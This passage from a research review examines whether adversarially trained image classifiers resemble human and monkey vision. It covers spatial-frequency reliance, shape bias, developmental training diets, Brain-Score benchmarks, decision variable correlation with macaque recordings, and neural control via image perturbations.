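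People don't rely on the lowest frequencies either. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks need to recognise objects:

1. They turned ImageNet photographs grey and reduced them to 20% of their original contrast.
2. They added noise restricted to one of seven frequency bands, each one octave wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image.
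3. For each band, they found how much noise lowered accuracy to 50% in a choice among 16 categories. If a little noise is enough, the observer depends on that band.
4. They fitted a bell curve to the results. If its standard deviation is σ octaves, its width at half its height is

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

A σ of 0.42 gives a width of about one octave, the width found for people. The human curve peaked between 28 and 56 cycles per image, in the middle of the range. The networks' curves were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, and the widest belonged to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training generally widened the curve, making the networks vulnerable to noise at frequencies that do not disturb people.

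Across the 76 networks, a narrower curve went with a stronger preference for shape, but adversarial training strengthens that preference while widening the curve. Robust networks therefore cannot have come to prefer shape by adopting the human frequency band. The test itself may cause some of the widening, because robust networks do badly at low contrast, and noise at any frequency might disturb a network that is already close to failing on a faint, grey photograph.

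A more direct test is to make a network rely on chosen frequencies and see whether it becomes robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, started with networks that earlier researchers had trained to classify images while matching human brain scans. These networks were more robust than ordinary ones, even without adversarial training. Their robustness correlated almost perfectly with their reliance on the human band (rank correlation 0.98) and strongly with their reliance on the lowest frequencies (0.87).

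Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour those bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase of all other frequencies, which keeps the strength of each frequency but destroys the patterns it forms. Networks trained to favour the human band became less robust. Those trained to favour low frequencies gained a little robustness at best, although their reliance on frequencies shifted much more than that of the brain-guided networks. Few of the new networks matched brain scans better than ordinary ones did. None of these networks was adversarially trained, but the experiment shows that frequency can correlate almost perfectly with robustness without being its main cause.

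Spatial frequency may still account for part of the preference for shape. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, cite a 2026 finding by Wolff and colleagues that filtering out high frequencies gives ordinary classifiers some of the shape bias seen in image-generating models. In their own experiments, Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the balance between training a model to classify images and training it to estimate how probable images are. Shape bias was highest at intermediate balances, so the training objective also affects shape bias, even without adversarial attacks.

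### Training on images that sharpen as infant vision does

Shape preference can also come from imitating how human sight develops. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that began blurred, low in contrast and grey, and gradually became normal. The schedule followed measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, and in one version each pass through the training images represented two months of life. To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, they split each image into its frequency components and deleted those below a threshold, which they lowered as the simulated age increased.

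With ResNet-50 and a dataset of 1.5 million images, the version with the strongest restrictions reached a shape bias of 0.90, compared with 0.34 for standard training and about 0.96 for human adults. A milder version reached 0.70 and was also slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary images (65.0% and 63.0%). To see which part of development mattered, Lu and colleagues trained further networks with only some of the changes:

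| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| nothing (standard training) | 0.34 |
| sharpness | 0.41 |
| sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| all three | 0.85 |

Blur alone, which removes high frequencies, had little effect, while contrast sensitivity had a large one. This suggests that the strength of a pattern matters as well as its scale, as the 2019 median filter result also did. It doesn't rule out frequency as an explanation, because fine detail in photographs is usually weak, so the contrast threshold removes much of it too.

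The adversarially trained network in Lu and colleagues' comparison had a lower shape bias than every developmentally trained network, and was well below the human range. Lu and colleagues trained networks at perturbation budgets of about 0.26/255, 1/255 and 4/255. Gavrikov and colleagues found that shape preference grows with the budget, so the size of the gap depends on which network is used.

Developmental training also improved resistance to attack, but only modestly. Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% under PGD with a budget of about 0.26/255, which is about one-sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget. A network can therefore come close to human shape preference with far less adversarial robustness than adversarial training is meant to produce.

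Lu and colleagues also used pictures in which the parts of a scene form a hidden shape, such as a forest whose trees make the outline of a cat. There are 16 shapes and 11 kinds of scene. The developmental network with the strongest restrictions recognised 36.2% of the shapes, and a standard ResNet-50 recognised 8.7%. On two-dimensional maps of the last hidden layer, the developmental networks grouped the pictures by shape, while the standard and adversarially trained networks grouped them mainly by scene.

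If robust networks organise ordinary photographs in the same way, they may place cats near dogs partly because the two appear against similar backgrounds. Tian and colleagues' experiment with white backgrounds also suggested this.

These pictures exaggerate the role of the scene, however, since it supplies nearly all their visible detail. The standard network also grouped them by scene, so adversarial training didn't remove this tendency but may not have caused it. Grouping by shape wouldn't show that a network had learned a label hierarchy either, because it could separate all 16 shapes perfectly and still put the cat next to the teapot. The shapes include five animals and five vehicles, so the same pictures could be used to test whether either kind of network places the animals together.

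A network with a high shape bias can still fail to recognise shapes in harder pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs with replaced textures had one of the higher shape biases in earlier comparisons, but it recognised only 14.3% of the hidden shapes and also grouped the pictures by scene. Adversarial training may therefore increase shape answers without improving shape recognition in general.

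### Human likeness and robustness across 118 networks

If robustness made networks resemble people in general, robust networks should score well on many different measures of resemblance. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* with 118 ImageNet networks and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public platform for comparing networks with biological vision. They measured robustness with AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. Brain-Score's neural benchmarks use brain recordings, its behavioural ones use people's responses, and its engineering ones measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images.

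Average scores predicted robustness poorly. The neural average explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. The behavioural average explained 7.1%, and the relation was statistically significant only at the smallest budget. The engineering average explained up to 27%. At the two larger budgets, many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

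The benchmarks that best predicted robustness all concerned texture or shape. They included three scores from cue-conflict tests and two based on how neurons in early visual areas respond to textures. This supports the suspicion that robustness is tied more to a few specific properties than to human likeness in general.

It is weaker evidence about adversarial training itself. Judging by their names, only a minority of the 118 networks were trained on attacked images, so most of the variation comes from other differences, such as architecture and training data. The attack budgets were also at most a quarter of the usual 4/255, because Hoak and colleagues wanted a range in which ordinary networks would not all score zero. Some of the 106 benchmarks will correlate with robustness by chance, though it is unlikely that so many concerned with the same property would do so.

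### Decision variable correlation

Qian and colleagues compared networks and monkeys using decision variable correlation, a finer measure than whether answers are right or wrong. When an observer decides whether a picture shows a boat or a car, we can treat the evidence as a single number, the decision variable. A high value means "clearly a boat", a low one means "clearly a car", and a value near the middle means the observer is unsure. Decision variable correlation measures how closely two observers agree on which boats are clear and which are doubtful.

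Suppose three observers classify these four boats correctly, with the following evidence for "boat":

| Picture | Monkey | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| first boat | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| second boat | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| third boat | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| fourth boat | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Correlation with the monkey | | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Accuracy is the same for all three, but only network A tends to find the same pictures easy as the monkey does.

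Qian and colleagues estimated the decision variable because it can't be read directly from a brain. They reduced each set of neural or network responses to its 25 main components and found the direction that best separated two classes. Each picture's position along that direction was its decision variable. They calculated the correlation separately within each class, then averaged over all pairs of classes. If they had pooled the classes, any two accurate observers would have seemed similar just because both gave, say, boats higher values than cars.

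Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation, even if the underlying evidence is identical. To correct for this, they split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and estimated a decision variable from each half. They then divided the typical correlation between observers by the typical correlation between halves of the same observer:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

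If the correlation is 0.24 between observers and 0.80 between halves, the corrected value is 0.30.

The recordings came from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes, including animals, boats, cars and faces. They covered about 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and IT, two higher stages of the visual pathway. These were the average correlations:

| Comparison | Correlation |
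|---|---|
| one monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The robust networks had become very similar to each other, despite their different architectures, but no more similar to the monkeys. Their lower accuracy doesn't seem to explain why they came no closer to the monkeys. Among the standard networks, those with lower ImageNet accuracy were more similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity). By that trend, the accuracy lost in adversarial training should have made the robust networks more similar to the monkeys.

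The nine networks that Qian and colleagues tested had similar training methods, which may partly explain why they agreed with each other. The 17 robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed much less, but the test images were selected because robust classifiers disagreed about them.

There were only two monkeys, so the figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair. The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is smaller than the spread among the standard networks, so the evidence shows no improvement but doesn't establish a decline. The measure also doesn't directly test for a label hierarchy. "Animals" is a single class in this dataset, so a network could place cats near dogs as people do and still disagree with the monkeys about which animal photographs are the clearest.

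### Controlling neurons with images

Another line of research gives robust networks a better result. If a network captures what drives a neuron, researchers should be able to use it to design images that change the neuron's activity. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, did this at 21 recording sites in a monkey's IT cortex. After screening candidate networks, they chose a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 2 and added a layer that predicted the response at each site. They then repeated the following cycle for six days:

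1. Use the network to compute perturbations that should raise or lower the response at a site.
2. Show the monkey the original and perturbed photographs and record its neurons.
3. Retrain the network on the recordings, so that it predicts the neurons better the next day.

The effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. These perturbations had an l2 norm of 1, which is smaller than the l2 norm of changing one pixel from black to white.

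Guo and colleagues also compared the sensitivity of neural sites in IT with that of individual network units, scaling each by its normal range of responses. Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were much closer to the sites, though slightly less sensitive. The sites could be more sensitive than measured, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them.

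*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also reports that networks made robust have directions of sensitivity like those in the brain, while standard networks do not. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a leading network model of the visual pathway to change the activity of chosen groups of IT neurons in three monkeys. On average, they moved the activity by 2.7 times its normal standard deviation in the intended direction, and much less in unintended directions. They focused on one model, so their results show how precise such control can be, but not how much adversarial training contributes to it.

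Reznik and colleagues cite two related studies from August 2026. Prince, Wang and colleagues report that researchers can use neural control to distinguish between leading models of the visual cortex. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere report that adversarial robustness substantially improves predictions of activity across the human auditory cortex, so the benefit may extend beyond vision.

These findings are compatible with the low decision variable correlations. A network can contain the information that a monkey's brain uses but give it different weight when separating classes. Suppose two unrelated features of equal variance, u and v, help distinguish boats from cars. The monkey's decision variable is 7u + v and the network's is u + 7v. Their correlation is

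$$\frac{7\times 1 + 1\times 7}{7^2+1^2} = \frac{14}{50} = 0.28$$

which is close to what Qian and colleagues found. Yet the network represents both features, so a researcher who fits a new output layer to the monkey's responses can recover 7u + v exactly. Control studies fit such a layer to the neurons, while decision variable correlation uses the direction that best separates the classes in each observer.

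A standard network may represent u and v equally well in photographs, so fitting a layer does not explain why it would be worse at controlling neurons. The difference could appear when researchers optimise an image. A faint pattern may raise a standard network's measure of u without affecting the monkey's neurons, just as it can change the network's label without people noticing. A robust network needs a larger change, which is more likely to affect the neurons too.

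Better control of neurons is not evidence that a classifier has learned human categories. Guo and colleagues used perturbations of l2 size 10 to raise the firing rate at 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for photographs from the category each site responded to most strongly. Most of the perturbed images did not look like that category.
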